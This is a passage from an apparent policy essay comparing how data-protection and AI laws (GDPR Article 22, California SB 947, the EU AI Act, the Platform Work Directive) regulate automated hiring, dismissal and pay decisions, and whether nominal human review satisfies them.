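Laws about data and AI generally treat hiring and dismissal alike, but the two labour laws protect workers much more than job applicants. One reason may be that a dismissed employee loses an income she relies on, while a rejected applicant loses only the chance of one. Another may be that unions represent people who have jobs.

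The time needed for human review is probably another reason. If the sales employer dismisses four people a year and spends three hours on each case, review takes 12 hours a year. Reading 800 rejected applications at six minutes each takes 80 hours for a single round of hiring. Protecting employees first makes sense if legislators want to require careful review where organisations have time for it.

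It is a worse fit if they want to prevent the most harm. Someone who is dismissed once and soon finds another job may lose less than an applicant whom a shared model rejects at every employer in her trade. The laws also let employers automate decisions at the stage where machines reject the most people and mistakes are hardest to notice.

### Does any law reserve the making of rules?

None of the six laws in the table requires a person to choose the target, the criteria or the threshold. Article 22 and SB 947's human corroboration requirement both concern decisions about individuals. The corroboration requirement lets an employee object that the log is wrong, but not that twelve unconfirmed orders are too few to justify dismissal.

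Legislators limit what rules may contain. Discrimination law applies to a rule whoever wrote it, and SB 947 forbids using a system to infer an employee's protected characteristics, such as religion. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks and check their training data. These requirements affect the rule before anyone applies it to a person.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to treating rule-making as something people should influence. If the delivery platform from the earlier example operated in the EU, it would have to consult riders' representatives before introducing a system that searches every night for the lowest fee riders will accept. Whether the platform would have to consult them again when the system lowered fees in one district is much less clear, because each nightly change might be too small to count as substantial, even if the changes added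 up to a new pay policy. The directive would still let the algorithm set the fees, but a person would have to decide whether to close a rider's account.

The law's emphasis on individual decisions is understandable, because a harmful decision has a known date, an identifiable victim and usually somebody to sue, while a rule affects many people slightly before it visibly harms any of them. But this emphasis gives people the most control over the step where the evidence for machine accuracy is strongest, and the least over the value judgements that accuracy can't settle.

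### Can an employer comply with a nominal review?

If the sales employer's recruiter approves 800 rejections in a four-hour afternoon, she spends 18 seconds on each. In Europe, Article 22 would probably still cover these decisions. Data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token involvement doesn't count.

Courts have been willing to examine whether the people who sign off on decisions really review them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. The drivers had to go to court and then appeal to get this finding, and few applicants would do that over one rejection. An employer also knows far more than the applicant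 about what its recruiters did to review an application.

A reviewer who spends five minutes on an application and nearly always agrees with the machine is a harder case. Because she has considered the application, the decision may no longer be solely automated, although the evidence on human review suggests that she will often follow the machine when it is wrong. The applicant may then lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22. The applicant may also lose the right to the explanation that the court required in the Austrian case, because that right mainly covers decisions under Article 22.

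California's law has a similar weakness in the word "primarily", which it doesn't define. An employer that says the software was only one of several factors needn't send the notice or have anyone corroborate the output, so the employee may never learn that a system was involved. If a case reaches an official or a court and someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That shift in the burden of proof is valuable, but somebody first has to know about the system.

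Some of the other laws give employers less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because employers owe the same explanation or appeal with or without one. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system only supported. The AI Act's right to an explanation and Colorado's original right of appeal also apply when a person makes the final decision.
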